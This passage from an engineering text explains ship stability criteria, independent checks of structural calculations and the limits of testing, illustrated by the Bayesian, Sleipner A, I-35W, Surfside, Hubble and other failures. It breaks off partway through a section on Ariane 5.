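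Naval Gazing gives 34° as the ship's point of no return, well short of 54°. Both figures could be right, because the angle of vanishing stability applies to a ship with nothing pushing it over. In a strong wind, a ship capsizes at a smaller angle if the wind's heeling moment exceeds the ship's remaining righting moment. Naval Gazing doesn't explain how the 34° was calculated, so this is only a possible explanation.

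### Rules for the whole curve

Regulators now set minimum values for the whole righting-lever curve as well as for GM. The main international standard is the 2008 Intact Stability Code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. "Intact" means that the hull has no damage letting in water. For most cargo and passenger ships of 24 metres or longer, its general requirements are:

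- GM must be at least 0.15 metres.
- The righting lever must be at least 0.20 metres at some heel of 30° or more.
- The lever must not reach its peak before 25°.
- The area under the curve must reach set minimums up to 30°, up to 40° or the downflooding angle if that is smaller, and between the two.

The area represents the energy needed to heel the ship, which matters because a sudden gust can roll a ship further than a steady wind of the same strength. In a separate calculation, a steady wind blows from the side, waves roll the ship towards the wind, and then a gust one and a half times as strong as the steady wind pushes it back. The curve must have enough area left to stop the roll.

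The code has special rules for barges, but its general rules still show why checking GM alone isn't enough. Both invented barges have more than four times the minimum GM. The one with 2 metres of freeboard also meets the requirements for the righting lever curve. The other fails all of them because its righting lever peaks near 14° of heel and is negative at 30°.

For approval, the yard first submits the hull shape, weights and stability calculations to the government whose flag the ship will fly, or to a classification society acting for it. When the ship is nearly complete, a surveyor attends the inclining test, and the yard recalculates the curves from the measured weight and centre of gravity. The approved results go into a stability book, which the master uses to load and operate the ship safely. International rules let a government excuse a cargo ship from the inclining test if a sister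 ship has had one, but somebody has to confirm that the second ship's weight is close enough to the first's.

This gives the master the information that Milne lacked. It is useful only for the conditions that somebody calculated.

### The Bayesian

The 56-metre sailing yacht *Bayesian* had an approved stability book. At 4:06 am on 19 August 2024, it was at anchor off Porticello, Sicily, with its sails furled, when a violent downburst struck. A downburst is a rush of air that descends from a thunderstorm and spreads out along the surface. The wind reached at least 68 knots and pushed the yacht onto its side in less than 15 seconds. The yacht flooded and sank, and seven of the 22 people aboard died.

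The yacht flew the British flag, so the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) investigated. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the foundering of the sailing yacht Bayesian* (2026), the yacht was vulnerable to a knockdown in severe winds even with no sails set. The approved stability information didn't identify this danger. In MAIB's *Bayesian report and safety flyer published* (2026), the chief inspector said this was because nobody had ever assessed the yacht at anchor with its sails down.

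The stability book told the crew how far the yacht could safely heel under sail. But Yachting World's *Why did the Bayesian sink?* quotes the investigators' finding that the book had no such information for the "motoring condition", with no sails set and the centreboard (a movable fin under the hull) raised. The crew rarely lowered the centreboard at anchor because the yacht then swung about and jerked on its cable, which could drag the anchor.

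The wind still pushes on a mast more than 72 metres high after the sails are lowered. The Professional Yachting Association, which represents yacht crews, summarised the technical findings in SuperyachtNews' *Bayesian crew officially exonerated*. The bare mast produced more than 56% of the wind's heeling moment, and the furled sails and rigging another 20%. Gusts of 60 to 68 knots from the side were enough to overwhelm the righting lever. Wind force increases with the square of wind speed, so a 68-knot gust pushes about five times as hard as the 30-knot wind the crew had met minutes earlier.

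With the centreboard up, the *Bayesian*'s angle of vanishing stability was 73°. The yacht was built to the British Large Commercial Yacht Code (LY2), which required single-hulled sailing yachts to have positive stability up to 90° but allowed exceptions for yachts over 45 metres that met other criteria under sail. The crew had an automatic system to let out the sails when the yacht heeled too far, but it could not help at anchor, when no sails were set.

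The yacht's approval failed in two ways. Schuler (2026), in *Bayesian Disaster Prompts Calls for Overhaul of Superyacht Safety Standards*, reports that neither LY2 nor the later Red Ensign Group Yacht Code required certain single-hulled yachts to be assessed for the risk of a knockdown with their sails down. This was a failure of validation, because the requirements left out a condition in which a cruising yacht spends much of its time.

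The other failure was in verification. Investigators found that the *Bayesian* did not meet LY2's minimum downflooding angle but was approved anyway. The code contained the right requirement, and a check against it should have found the shortfall. MAIB concluded that the shortfall did not directly contribute to the accident. According to the yachting association's summary, water entered only after the wind had forced the yacht past 47.5°, when it could no longer recover.

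Experts for the Italian prosecutors, however, called the weather "little more than a squall" and blamed the crew for underestimating it and for failing to use certain safety devices properly (The Maritime Executive, *Prosecutors' Report Faults Bayesian's Crew for Sinking*, 2026). Yachting World reports that three crew members are under investigation but that nobody has brought criminal charges. The yachting association says that MAIB "exonerated" the crew. That overstates MAIB's findings, because MAIB says the purpose of its report is not to determine liability.

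Whether or not the crew could have prepared better, the documents gave them no figure for the wind speed that would knock the yacht down. With one, they might have started the engines and turned the bow into the wind earlier, or lowered the centreboard despite the risk of dragging the anchor. But the forecast gave no warning of downbursts, so they might still have had too little time.

MAIB has asked the Red Ensign Group, which brings together the British shipping registers, to study how vulnerable other single-hulled sailing yachts are and to change its code accordingly. The calculation needs the area and height of the mast and furled sails, the wind speed, and the righting-lever curve with the centreboard up. A naval architect could do this calculation for an existing yacht before the code changes, if the owner asked.

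## Checking a strength calculation by a second route

A shipyard can check its stability calculation by tilting the real ship a degree or two, but engineers can't check a bridge's strength calculation by loading the finished bridge until it breaks. They use a second route instead, which is any way of reaching a result without repeating the steps of the original calculation. It can be three lines of arithmetic that take minutes or another firm's computer model that takes weeks.

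### One beam and five checks

A hypothetical floor beam 8 metres long rests on a wall at each end and carries 25 kilonewtons per metre. Its ends are free to rotate as it sags. The designer needs the bending moment at midspan, which measures how strongly the loads bend the beam there. A computer program gives 200 kilonewton-metres (kNm), a unit of force multiplied by distance.

The quickest check is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The beam carries 8 × 25 = 200 kilonewtons, or about 20 tonnes, which is believable for a strip of floor a few metres wide. Hanson (2006), in *Quick Methods*, gives a rule of thumb that a steel beam's depth should be about a twenty-fourth of its span, which is 33 centimetres here. If the program's output is a beam 12 centimetres deep, something is probably wrong. An estimate like this takes a minute and finds a misplaced decimal point, but it will miss an error of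 30%.

An equilibrium check takes a little longer and relies on the fact that the forces on anything that stays still must balance. The upward forces at the supports, called reactions, must therefore add up to the load. Here each wall should push up with 100 kilonewtons. If the program's reactions total only 160, part of the load is missing from the model. For a whole building, Hanson recommends comparing the sum of the vertical reactions with the weight the engineer expects, and doing the same for the sideways forces in two directions. The checker has to work out the expected load separately, because the reactions will match the load in the program even if the designer typed the wrong one.

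For a hand calculation, the checker imagines cutting the beam at midspan and looks at the left half. The wall pushes up with 100 kN, 4 metres from the cut, which produces a moment of 400 kNm. The load on that half is also 100 kN, centred 2 metres from the cut, and produces 200 kNm in the opposite direction. The midspan moment is the difference, 200 kNm. In general, it is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. Real floors are more complicated, so the checker leaves out small openings, treats a slightly uneven load as even, and accepts some difference from the computer's answer.

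Many shapes have no such formula. For these, engineers use finite element programs, which divide a structure into a mesh of small pieces, called elements, and calculate approximately how each one deforms. If the elements are too large, the program smooths out forces that change quickly from place to place.

Suppose a very crude program reports only the average shear force in each element. Shear force tends to slide one slice of the beam past the next, and in this beam it falls steadily from 100 kilonewtons at the wall to zero at midspan. The highest shear force that the program reports depends on the mesh:

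| Elements in the beam | Highest shear reported (kilonewtons) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 75 |
| 8 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 93.75 |

Real programs handle a straight beam much better than this, but they can make similar errors near corners and joints. To check for such errors, the analyst halves the size of the elements and runs the model again. If the answer barely changes, the mesh was probably fine enough. On a large structure, refining the mesh can take days.

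The most expensive check is a separate model that another engineer builds from the drawings. *Design analysis and code checking of a large reinforced concrete structure* describes how engineers modelled the Draugen offshore platform for this kind of verification. Models of such platforms can have up to 1.5 million degrees of freedom, which are the separate movements the program must solve for. Engineers also make local calculations where they know the main method is inaccurate.

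### The same beam with the wrong supports

Now suppose the designer forgets to tell the program that the ends can rotate. The program treats them as fixed, as if the beam ran rigidly into massive walls. The results change as follows:

| | Ends free to rotate (correct) | Ends fixed (entered by mistake) |
|---|---|---|
| Moment at midspan | 200 kNm | 67 kNm |
| Moment at each end | 0 | 133 kNm |
| Midspan and end moments added | 200 kNm | 200 kNm |
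| Reaction at each wall | 100 kN | 100 kN |
| Sag at midspan, relative to the fixed beam | 5 | 1 |

Equilibrium requires the two moments to add up to 200 kNm in both columns. In the calculation for the left half of the beam, a fixed end adds a 133 kNm moment that opposes the bending at midspan, which leaves 67 kNm there. The supports affect only how that total is divided between the end and midspan, so the equilibrium check passes and the reactions are correct in both columns.

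This mistake can be dangerous. If the designer picks a steel beam of constant size for the largest moment in the model, 133 kNm, and applies the footbridge's combined safety factor of 1.65, the beam can bear 220 kNm. It will stand under the true moment of 200 kNm, but with 10% in reserve instead of 65%. In a reinforced concrete beam, the designer places steel bars where the model shows bending, so the middle of the beam could bear only about 110 kNm and would start to give way at little more than half the full load.

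To find the error, somebody has to check the supports, either by reading the program's input or by looking at the deflected shape, which is Hanson's first recommendation. A beam with fixed ends is level at the wall and then curves down, while one whose ends can rotate slopes from the start. *Quality Assurance of Structural Engineering Design* (Cai, 2008) lists supports, connections and computer input among the things designers should check in their own work.

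The drawings must match the model as well, since a model that correctly treats the ends as free doesn't help if the workshop welds them solid. Cai describes an approval review in which almost a third of the details on a design firm's standard sheet did not match the structure on its main plans.

Each check can reveal only certain errors. The table applies the five checks to four possible errors in the beam, assuming that the checker works out the load independently wherever the check uses it:

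| | Load entered as 2.5 instead of 25 | Ends fixed by mistake | Mesh too coarse | End bolts never calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-of-magnitude estimate | Finds it | Probably misses it | Finds only a gross error | Misses it |
| Adding up the reactions | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hand calculation of the beam | Finds it | Finds it if the checker decides afresh how the ends behave | Often finds it | Misses it |
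| Finer mesh | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Separate model | Finds it | Finds it on the same condition | Usually finds it | Finds it only if the checker includes the bolts |

A check that takes longer doesn't necessarily find more errors. Refining the mesh takes longer than adding up the reactions, but it will never reveal a misplaced decimal point in the load. The separate model is the strongest check in the table, but it fails if the two engineers share an error, or if the second engineer leaves out a critical part, as the reviewer of the Florida bridge did with its joints.

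### What engineers remember finding

Hanson interviewed 35 structural engineers at nine firms that specialise in buildings and asked how they had found unreasonable results. They described 67 specific cases and 20 common problems:

| How they found the error | Number out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Comparing two approaches, such as a hand calculation and a computer result | 23 |
| Recognising something from previous projects | 22 |
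| Discovering it during or after construction | 14 |
| Using a rule of thumb | 7 |
| Tracing the path of the forces to the foundation | 5 |
| Other strategies, many of them procedural | 14 |
| Could not remember | 2 |

Comparisons, rules of thumb and tracing forces account for 35 of the 87. Hanson points out that firms can teach these methods to junior engineers, who can't yet rely on experience.

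In 28 of the 67 specific cases, the engineer had found their own mistake, and in the other 39, one person had found another's. Hanson takes this as clear evidence for having a second person check the work, but he gives two reasons why the count could be misleading. Experienced engineers spend more time reviewing other people's work, and people may prefer not to talk about their own mistakes. The interviews also can't give a detection rate, because nobody can describe an error they never found. They are better evidence of which methods engineers use.

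### Fourteen engineers and one roof

A checker who builds a separate model will almost never get exactly the designer's answer, and has to decide how large a difference is worrying. Fröderberg's *Konceptuell design av bärande system* (2015) measured how much competent engineers differ on the same job. He paid Swedish engineers with an average of 12 years' experience for up to eight hours' work on each of two tasks, and gave them a week.

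Fourteen engineers designed a steel roof truss, a frame of triangles spanning 68 metres over a sports arena, from an architect's sketch. Their estimates of the steel it needed ranged from 20 to 50 tonnes. They largely agreed on the loads, and their support reactions matched closely, so adding up the reactions would not have revealed the difference. Fröderberg attributes the difference to inefficient arrangements of the diagonal bars in some designs and to bars much stronger than necessary.

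A truss of 50 tonnes isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the engineers had never designed this kind of roof, so their caution was reasonable. Fröderberg was more surprised that most of them kept the height in the architect's sketch, about 5.7 metres, although a common rule of thumb gives 6.8 and a deeper truss needs less steel. They had all used similar programs, which can't calculate anything without a definite geometry. When he asked the same people to sketch a timber alternative, they departed much further from the architect's shape.

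The other task matters more for safety. Sixteen engineers calculated the loads on the ground-floor columns of a five-storey concrete building, and at every column the highest answer was about three times the lowest. For one column, the answers ranged from 393 to 1,350 kilonewtons. Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015), in *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, call the task relatively well defined.

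Some of the spread arose because the engineers interpreted the inputs and design standards differently. But about half of them used a model that Fröderberg considers unsuitable because it ignored how much the columns and foundations deform under load. In a building with many columns, as in a table with many legs, equilibrium determines only the total load on the supports. Each column's share depends on how stiff the columns and foundations are. Fröderberg says there is no single right answer for such a building, but he estimates that designing a column for the loads these engineers calculated would make it about 10,000 times as likely to fail.

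Fröderberg interviewed the 13 engineers who had completed both tasks. Many felt alone with their responsibility, because colleagues almost always reviewed their drawings but not the calculations behind them. Sweden had abolished official checks on building projects in 1995 and relied mostly on self-checks. Fröderberg concludes that some kind of external review is needed, because otherwise a whole office or industry can adopt the same bad habit. His experiment supports the concern about unsuitable models, but he didn't test whether reviewers would have found them.

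### Sleipner A

The concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A sank near Stavanger on 23 August 1991 because its designers had trusted a finite element analysis that was badly wrong in one place. The base was a cluster of tall hollow cells with shafts rising from some of them. Its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it in a fjord to prepare for installing the deck when a wall cracked and water rushed in. All 14 people on board survived. The economic loss was about $700 million, according to an extract from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation.

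The wall was part of a tricell, a small triangular space where three of the round cells met. Water from the fjord filled the tricells and pressed outwards on their walls, with more pressure as the base went deeper. According to SINTEF, the analysis underestimated the shear in these walls by 47%.

A checker can see the size of this error by hand, using a horizontal strip of wall 1 metre high and about 4 metres long between its supports, with water on one side only. At a depth of 65 metres the water pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so the strip carries about 2,600 kilonewtons. The strip is symmetrical, so each end takes half, or about 1,300 kilonewtons. An answer 47% too low would be about 690 kilonewtons. This calculation requires neither finite elements nor the stiffness of the concrete.

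According to *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), the wall could fail at that depth only because the engineers had made a second mistake, which was to detail the steel reinforcement badly. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall had no stirrups, which are loops of steel that hold concrete together against shear, because the analysis had made them seem unnecessary. The straight bars with T-shaped heads across the joint were too short. If the designers had continued the stirrups further up the wall, or made the T-headed bars about half a metre longer, the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water.

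More careful analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of about 62 metres, close to the roughly 65 metres at which it broke. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Industriminne Draugen, 2018) reports that Norwegian Contractors also tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause. The builder's investigation and a separate one had reached the same main conclusion.

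Sleipner A was the twelfth platform base of its type, so its designers had many earlier projects to compare it with. Those projects may have made the computer's answer easier to accept. The 1997 paper recommends better coordination between the preliminary design and the large computer analysis, and more emphasis on basic mechanics in teaching. NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineers who use simulation, later turned the tricell into an exercise in which readers start with a coarse model of a sixth of it and refine the mesh to improve the solution.

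### The Hartford arena roof

The engineers of the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, had measurements that contradicted their computer model five years before the roof fell. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, about 110 metres long and 91 metres wide, on four supports. Workers assembled it on the ground and raised it in early 1973. Once in place, it sagged about twice as much as the model had predicted. The engineers said that some difference between theory and reality was to be expected. The contractor for the outer wall panels then found that the panels didn't fit the sagging frame, and adapted them.

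Some difference is normal, but the size mattered here. An ordinary steel frame sags by roughly its load divided by its stiffness. The stiffness of steel hardly varies from one bar to the next, so the frame had to be much heavier or much less stiff than the engineers thought, or both. Investigators later found that the designers had underestimated the roof's own weight by about a fifth, which would account for about a fifth more sag and leave most of the discrepancy unexplained.

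The more serious error concerned buckling, in which a slender bar under compression suddenly bows sideways. The designers had assumed that other bars braced the long top bars at their midpoints. On the real roof the bracing was much weaker than that, and some of the outer bars had hardly any in one direction. The force at which a slender bar buckles is

P = π²EI ÷ L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the length free to bow. Losing the brace at the midpoint doubles L and cuts P to a quarter. As with the beam's fixed ends, the designers had given the model supports that the structure didn't have.

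The roof collapsed under snow in the early hours of 18 January 1978. The arena was empty, but several thousand people had watched a basketball game there the evening before. Investigators disagreed about which part failed first. Even without knowing that, the engineers could have discovered in 1973 that the model was wrong by recalculating the roof's weight and comparing the bracing in the model with the actual joints. Workers could still have added bars then.

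### The I-35W bridge

The bridge that carried Interstate 35W over the Mississippi in Minneapolis stood for about 40 years with joints that were too weak. It was a steel truss, and at each joint a pair of steel sheets called gusset plates tied the bars together. The bridge collapsed during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people.

NTSB investigators found undersized plates at eight of the 112 joints on the main trusses. *Steel Plates in Collapsed Bridge Inadequate from Design Error, NTSB Says* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reports that these 16 plates were about half as thick as they should have been. Half the thickness leaves about half the area of steel to carry the force, which alone could use up a safety factor of two. The Federal Highway Administration's *Design Adequacy Report* notes that the plates at one of these joints, U10, failed early in the collapse.

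The NTSB found that quality control at the I-35W bridge's design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, had not ensured that anybody performed the appropriate calculations for the main truss plates. Federal and state officials then reviewed the design inadequately and missed the error. In January 2008 investigators still hadn't found the original designer's calculations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I-35W bridge part designed too thin*, so it was hard to reconstruct what had gone wrong.

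Load ratings, which calculate how much traffic an existing bridge can safely carry, gave later engineers another chance to find the thin plates. But engineers generally left gusset plates out of these ratings because they assumed the plates were stronger than the bars they joined. An engineer could therefore recalculate every bar correctly and still miss the weakest part of the bridge. Inspectors also paid too little attention to plates that had bowed out of shape.

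Meanwhile, the load on the bridge grew. MPR News' *NTSB final report* (2008) says that road crews added two inches of paving in the 1990s, and that about 270 tons of construction equipment and materials were on the bridge the day it fell. A properly sized plate would have had a margin for some of this added load. The NTSB listed the exclusion of gusset plates from load rating guidance and the lack of guidance on where to put construction loads among the major safety issues.

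### The Tretten bridge

The designers of the Tretten bridge in Norway didn't check for the type of failure that probably brought it down, because the standard they used didn't require that check. The bridge, a truss of steel and glulam (layers of timber glued together), opened in 2012 and fell into a river on 15 August 2022 with a lorry and a car on it. Both drivers escaped serious injury.

The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Sub-report 1 on the bridge collapse at Tretten on 15 August 2022* (2023) concludes that block shear in one of the timber diagonals most likely caused the collapse. In block shear, the fasteners at the end of a bar pull out a block of the surrounding wood. A joint's strength is the lowest load at which it can fail in any way. Suppose its fasteners can bear 900 kilonewtons, but the block tears out at 450. An engineer who calculates only the fasteners will report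 a strength of 900, twice the real one. A second engineer who checks the same list of failures will make the same error, even with an excellent model.

The Eurocodes had included block shear since 2004, after a building collapsed in Finland. The older Norwegian standard did not cover it, but a transitional rule allowed the designers to use that standard in 2009–2011. NSIA's *Sub-report 2 on the collapse of Tretten bridge on 15 August 2022* (2024) criticises everyone involved for choosing or accepting the older standard, though it acknowledges that the change to the Eurocodes was large and complex.

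A second calculation eventually found the problem. After another timber bridge, Perkolo, collapsed in 2016, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration recalculated Tretten under the newer rules and found that several joints were overloaded. At the joint that probably failed, investigators later put the calculated demand at about 200% of the permitted capacity, safety factors included. The engineers recommended strengthening the overloaded joints, but the administration neither strengthened them nor restricted traffic. NSIA believes the administration should have closed the bridge or limited traffic immediately in 2016.

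The bridge was carrying much less than the load it was designed for when it fell, so NSIA thinks years of heavy lorries had gradually weakened the wood. The six years of normal service after the recalculation may have looked like evidence that the bridge was sound, but its safety margin was probably still shrinking.

The same administration had built the bridge, controlled and approved its design, and reviewed it in 2016. NSIA questions whether this makes safety decisions independent enough, and asks the transport ministry to look into it.

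### Champlain Towers South

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, stood for 40 years with a design that fell far short of the building code. Part of it collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its technical findings in June 2026. It is still writing the final report (NIST, 2026), which Foreman, Estrich and Lane expect later in the year (*Structural Building Codes and Standards Developers Respond to Champlain Towers South Collapse*, 2026).

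The investigators concluded that the failure most likely began about three weeks before the collapse, in the concrete deck around the swimming pool. The deck was a flat slab resting directly on columns in the garage below. The slab broke by punching shear at one column and, about two weeks later, at another. In punching shear, a slab cracks in a ring and begins to slide down as if the column had punched through it. Neighbouring columns took the load until they failed too. When the deck tore away from the tower, it damaged two joints that held up the floors above.

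An engineer can do a rough punching check for one column in a few minutes. The demand is the load per square metre multiplied by the area of slab the column supports. The capacity is roughly the length of the ring around the column, multiplied by the depth of the slab down to its steel and by the shear stress the concrete can bear.

NIST (2026) hired an experienced design firm to check the original design independently, against both the codes of its time and today's codes. Under both, the firm found widespread shortfalls in the slab's bending strength and in its connections to the columns. In some places the design provided less than half the strength the original code required. NIST also found limitations in that code, so full compliance would not have solved every problem.

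The investigators used several routes to determine the slab's strength when it failed. They calculated the loads and movements with detailed finite element models and compared them with a theory of how shear cracks widen. A university laboratory also built eight full-scale copies of the connections, some with deliberately corroded steel, and loaded them until they broke.

The builders also departed from the drawings. The top layer of steel bars generally lay about 2 inches below the surface instead of three-quarters of an inch. In a hypothetical slab 24 centimetres thick, lowering the bars by that much would reduce the depth that resists bending by about 15%. At one column, only two bars in each direction passed over the top, where the drawings required four. Planters heavier than the designers had drawn, and then new paving on a bed of sand, later added weight to the deck, and corrosion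 weakened the steel. According to NIST, the original design and construction account for most of the lost margin, and corrosion probably used up what remained.

Anyone with the drawings could have found the design errors at any time after 1981 by recalculating the connections. But the recalculation would still have overestimated the connections' strength, because the drawings show the bars where the builders should have put them. An engineer would have had to scan the slab or cut into it to find out where the bars really were.

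## Testing before release and reading the result

Engineers recalculating the Surfside slab from its drawings would have missed the misplaced steel bars, no matter how many of them checked it. A test load would have acted on the bars where they really were. A test can therefore reveal an error that the designer and every checker share.

A test result can mislead because people have to choose the conditions, trust the measuring instrument and decide what counts as a pass. The Hubble Space Telescope, the Ariane 5 rocket and Volkswagen's diesel cars all passed tests despite having serious faults.

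### What each kind of test leaves out

In a proof load test, engineers put a known load on the finished structure, usually somewhat more than they expect it to carry in service. For the footbridge, they might use 1.25 times the crowd load, or 6.25 kilonewtons per square metre, which water bags about 64 centimetres deep would provide. Including the deck's own weight, each rod would carry 4 × 6.25 + 4 × 2.5 = 35 kilonewtons. If the designer had misread the table and chosen 10-millimetre rods, which can carry less than 22 kilonewtons, the rods would start to yield before the bags were half full.

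But the 14-millimetre rods chosen by the designer who forgot the deck's weight would pass, because they can bear about 42 kilonewtons. The engineers would need to apply about 1.6 times the crowd load to expose the error. The test also lasts only a day or two, too short to show fatigue or corrosion. And an even load can strain an arch less than a crowd gathered on one half of it.

Engineers can test a scale model before building the real thing, but some effects change with size. A one-tenth-scale steel model of the footbridge has a thousandth of the weight, while its rods have a hundredth of the cross-section. Its own weight therefore stresses it only a tenth as much, so the engineers have to add weights to make up the difference. They tow a 1:25 ship model at a fifth of the real ship's speed (the square root of 25 is 5) so that it makes waves of the right shape. Friction with the water follows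 a different rule, so they calculate it separately. Small models also seldom reproduce bolts and welds, so a model of the I-35W bridge might well have had sound joints.

A prototype is full-size and works, but its makers may build it differently from the product they sell. The kettle company might machine its first ten kettles from solid plastic, and the moulded ones could still warp.

An end-to-end test runs the complete system from its first input to its final output. It's particularly good at finding errors between parts that work separately, such as the mismatched units that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. But it usually comes late, and engineers often replace a costly or dangerous part with a simulation, so the test doesn't check the real part.

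### Predicting the result first

Before the footbridge test, the engineers should write down what they expect to measure and what they will accept. Suppose the rods are 4 metres long. The water adds 25 kilonewtons to each, so the predicted stretch is

25,000 × 4,000 ÷ (201 × 210,000) ≈ 2.4 millimetres

where 201 is the rod's cross-section in square millimetres and 210,000 is the stiffness of steel in newtons per square millimetre. For the pass limit, the engineers require every rod to return to within 0.1 millimetres of its original length afterwards, which shows that the steel hasn't stretched for good.

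They then calibrate the gauge on a steel block whose thickness they know from another source. They record the temperature, because a 4-metre rod that warms by 10°C grows by almost half a millimetre, a fifth of the stretch they are looking for. The load should resemble real use as closely as possible, so they repeat the test with water on only half the deck.

The rods stretch by 3.1 millimetres and return to their original length. The bridge has passed, but the rods stretched about 30% more than predicted, so the engineers measure them and discover that the workshop fitted 14-millimetre rods instead of 16-millimetre ones. Without a written prediction, 3.1 millimetres would probably have looked like a good result.

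An unexplained difference between the predicted and measured results is a finding even when the design passes the test. The Hartford engineers said of their sagging roof that some difference is normal, but that doesn't explain the difference. Somebody must also be willing to act on a bad result, and nobody was after the *Vasa*'s stability test.

A correct prediction doesn't rule out every error. If the designer forgets the deck's weight and specifies 14-millimetre rods, the prediction will be 3.1 millimetres and the measurement will match it. The deck is already hanging from the rods when the engineers set the gauge to zero, so they measure only the effect of the water.

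### How much a run of passes is worth

A manufacturer can repeat a test on many copies of a product. Suppose a kettle should switch itself off when it boils dry, and the maker tries this on 300 kettles without a failure. If each kettle independently fails with probability p, the chance that n kettles all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

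(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut is a little too high for small numbers, so this table gives the exact limits:

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The maker's 300 clean trials therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the company sells half a million kettles, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 5,000 that don't switch off. The company would need about 3 million clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

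A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the maker would need about 475 trials to claim "below 1%" again. A team short of time therefore has a reason to blame the failure on a fault in the test.

The limit applies only to the conditions tried. If 5% of buyers live where the water is very hard, and limescale there always jams the switch, a maker that tests every kettle with soft water can record 300 trials without a failure when the true failure rate is at least 5%. The trials must also be independent. Boiling one kettle dry 300 times shows a lot about that kettle but very little about how the others differ from it.

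The arithmetic also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only 60%, the limit becomes 5/n, or 1.7% after 300 trials.

For the footbridge, n is 1, so counting passes is almost useless. Testing a one-off structure is informative mainly because the engineers can compare a measurement with a prediction, so the extra 0.7 millimetres of stretch matters more than the pass.

### The Hubble mirror

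Perkin-Elmer made the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror and repeatedly measured it with an incorrectly assembled instrument. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces how this happened and why nobody corrected the error before the launch in April 1990.

The Hubble Space Telescope's primary mirror is 2.4 metres across, and its surface departs slightly from a sphere, which makes it hard to test. Opticians use a null corrector, a set of small lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped surface look spherical. They measure the mirror through it, polish away whatever looks too high, and measure again. If the corrector is wrong, they polish its error into the glass. The mirror then looks excellent in a final measurement through the same corrector, because it was polished to match that corrector. Perkin-Elmer relied on one corrector for both the polishing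 and the final verification, and NASA had accepted that plan.

The corrector contained two mirrors and a lens, and their spacing had to be accurate to within a hundredth of a millimetre. To set the spacing, technicians reflected light off the polished end of a metal rod of known length. A cap with a small hole covered the end of the rod, and some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken off around the hole. The investigators think the light probably reflected off the bare patch of the cap instead of the rod. This put the lens 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times the allowed error.

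The adjusting screws ran out of travel before the lens reached what seemed to be its correct position, so the technicians added spacers. This was a warning sign, but the investigators found no record that anyone had asked why a purpose-built instrument needed spacers.

Two other tests then showed the error. Perkin-Elmer aligned the main null corrector using an inverse null corrector, a device that imitates a perfect mirror. This test should have produced a clean pattern, but the pattern was distorted every time. Staff saw the same kind of distortion when they measured the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror with another null corrector, built only from lenses. They blamed the inverse corrector and the lens corrector, because they considered only the main corrector precise enough to be reliable.

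They were partly right about the precision. They wanted an accuracy of 0.01 wavelengths of light. The lens corrector was accurate to about 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse corrector to about 0.14, so neither could certify the mirror. But the mirror's error was about 0.4 wavelengths, roughly twenty times the uncertainty of the lens corrector and three times that of the inverse corrector, so either device could detect it.

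In most cases the test procedures didn't specify the expected result, so inexperienced staff had nothing to compare the patterns with. Some people in the division that made the mirror were deeply concerned about the discrepancies, but there is no sign that they formally raised their concerns outside the division. Perkin-Elmer's best optical scientists, who had designed the instruments, didn't monitor how the division used them. The project was also over budget, late and under threat of cancellation. After the polishing, managers abandoned the final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money.

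Perkin-Elmer had earlier made a successful 1.5-metre demonstration mirror with the same technology, but that prototype didn't use the longer measuring rod that the larger mirror needed. The longer rod didn't fit into the assembled corrector, so nobody could use it to recheck the spacing, as they could have done with the prototype's shorter rod.

A full end-to-end test of the telescope's optics would have cost about as much as the optics. The investigators accept that this cost was hard to justify for a full-precision test, but say a much less demanding test could have found an error this large. An advisory group had suggested simple tests for gross error, but the project didn't run them. NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror, which Kodak checked with two correctors of different designs, but nobody used that mirror or Kodak's instruments to check Perkin-Elmer's work.

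In orbit, the Hubble telescope spread 70% of a star's light over a circle seven times as wide as the specification allowed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the flaw threatened up to half the planned experiments and observations. Because Perkin-Elmer had left the faulty corrector in place after the work ended, investigators could measure the misplaced lens and calculate its effect on the mirror. Astronauts installed correcting optics in December 1993.

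### Ariane 5

The guidance units on the first Ariane 5 rocket worked as their specification required, but the specification left out the new rocket's flight path. On 4 June 1996, the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reconstructed the cause from flight data and the two recovered guidance units (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The units measured the rocket's position and movement. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, including a function that aligned them before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let controllers restart the countdown quickly if they halted it in its last seconds, and they had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

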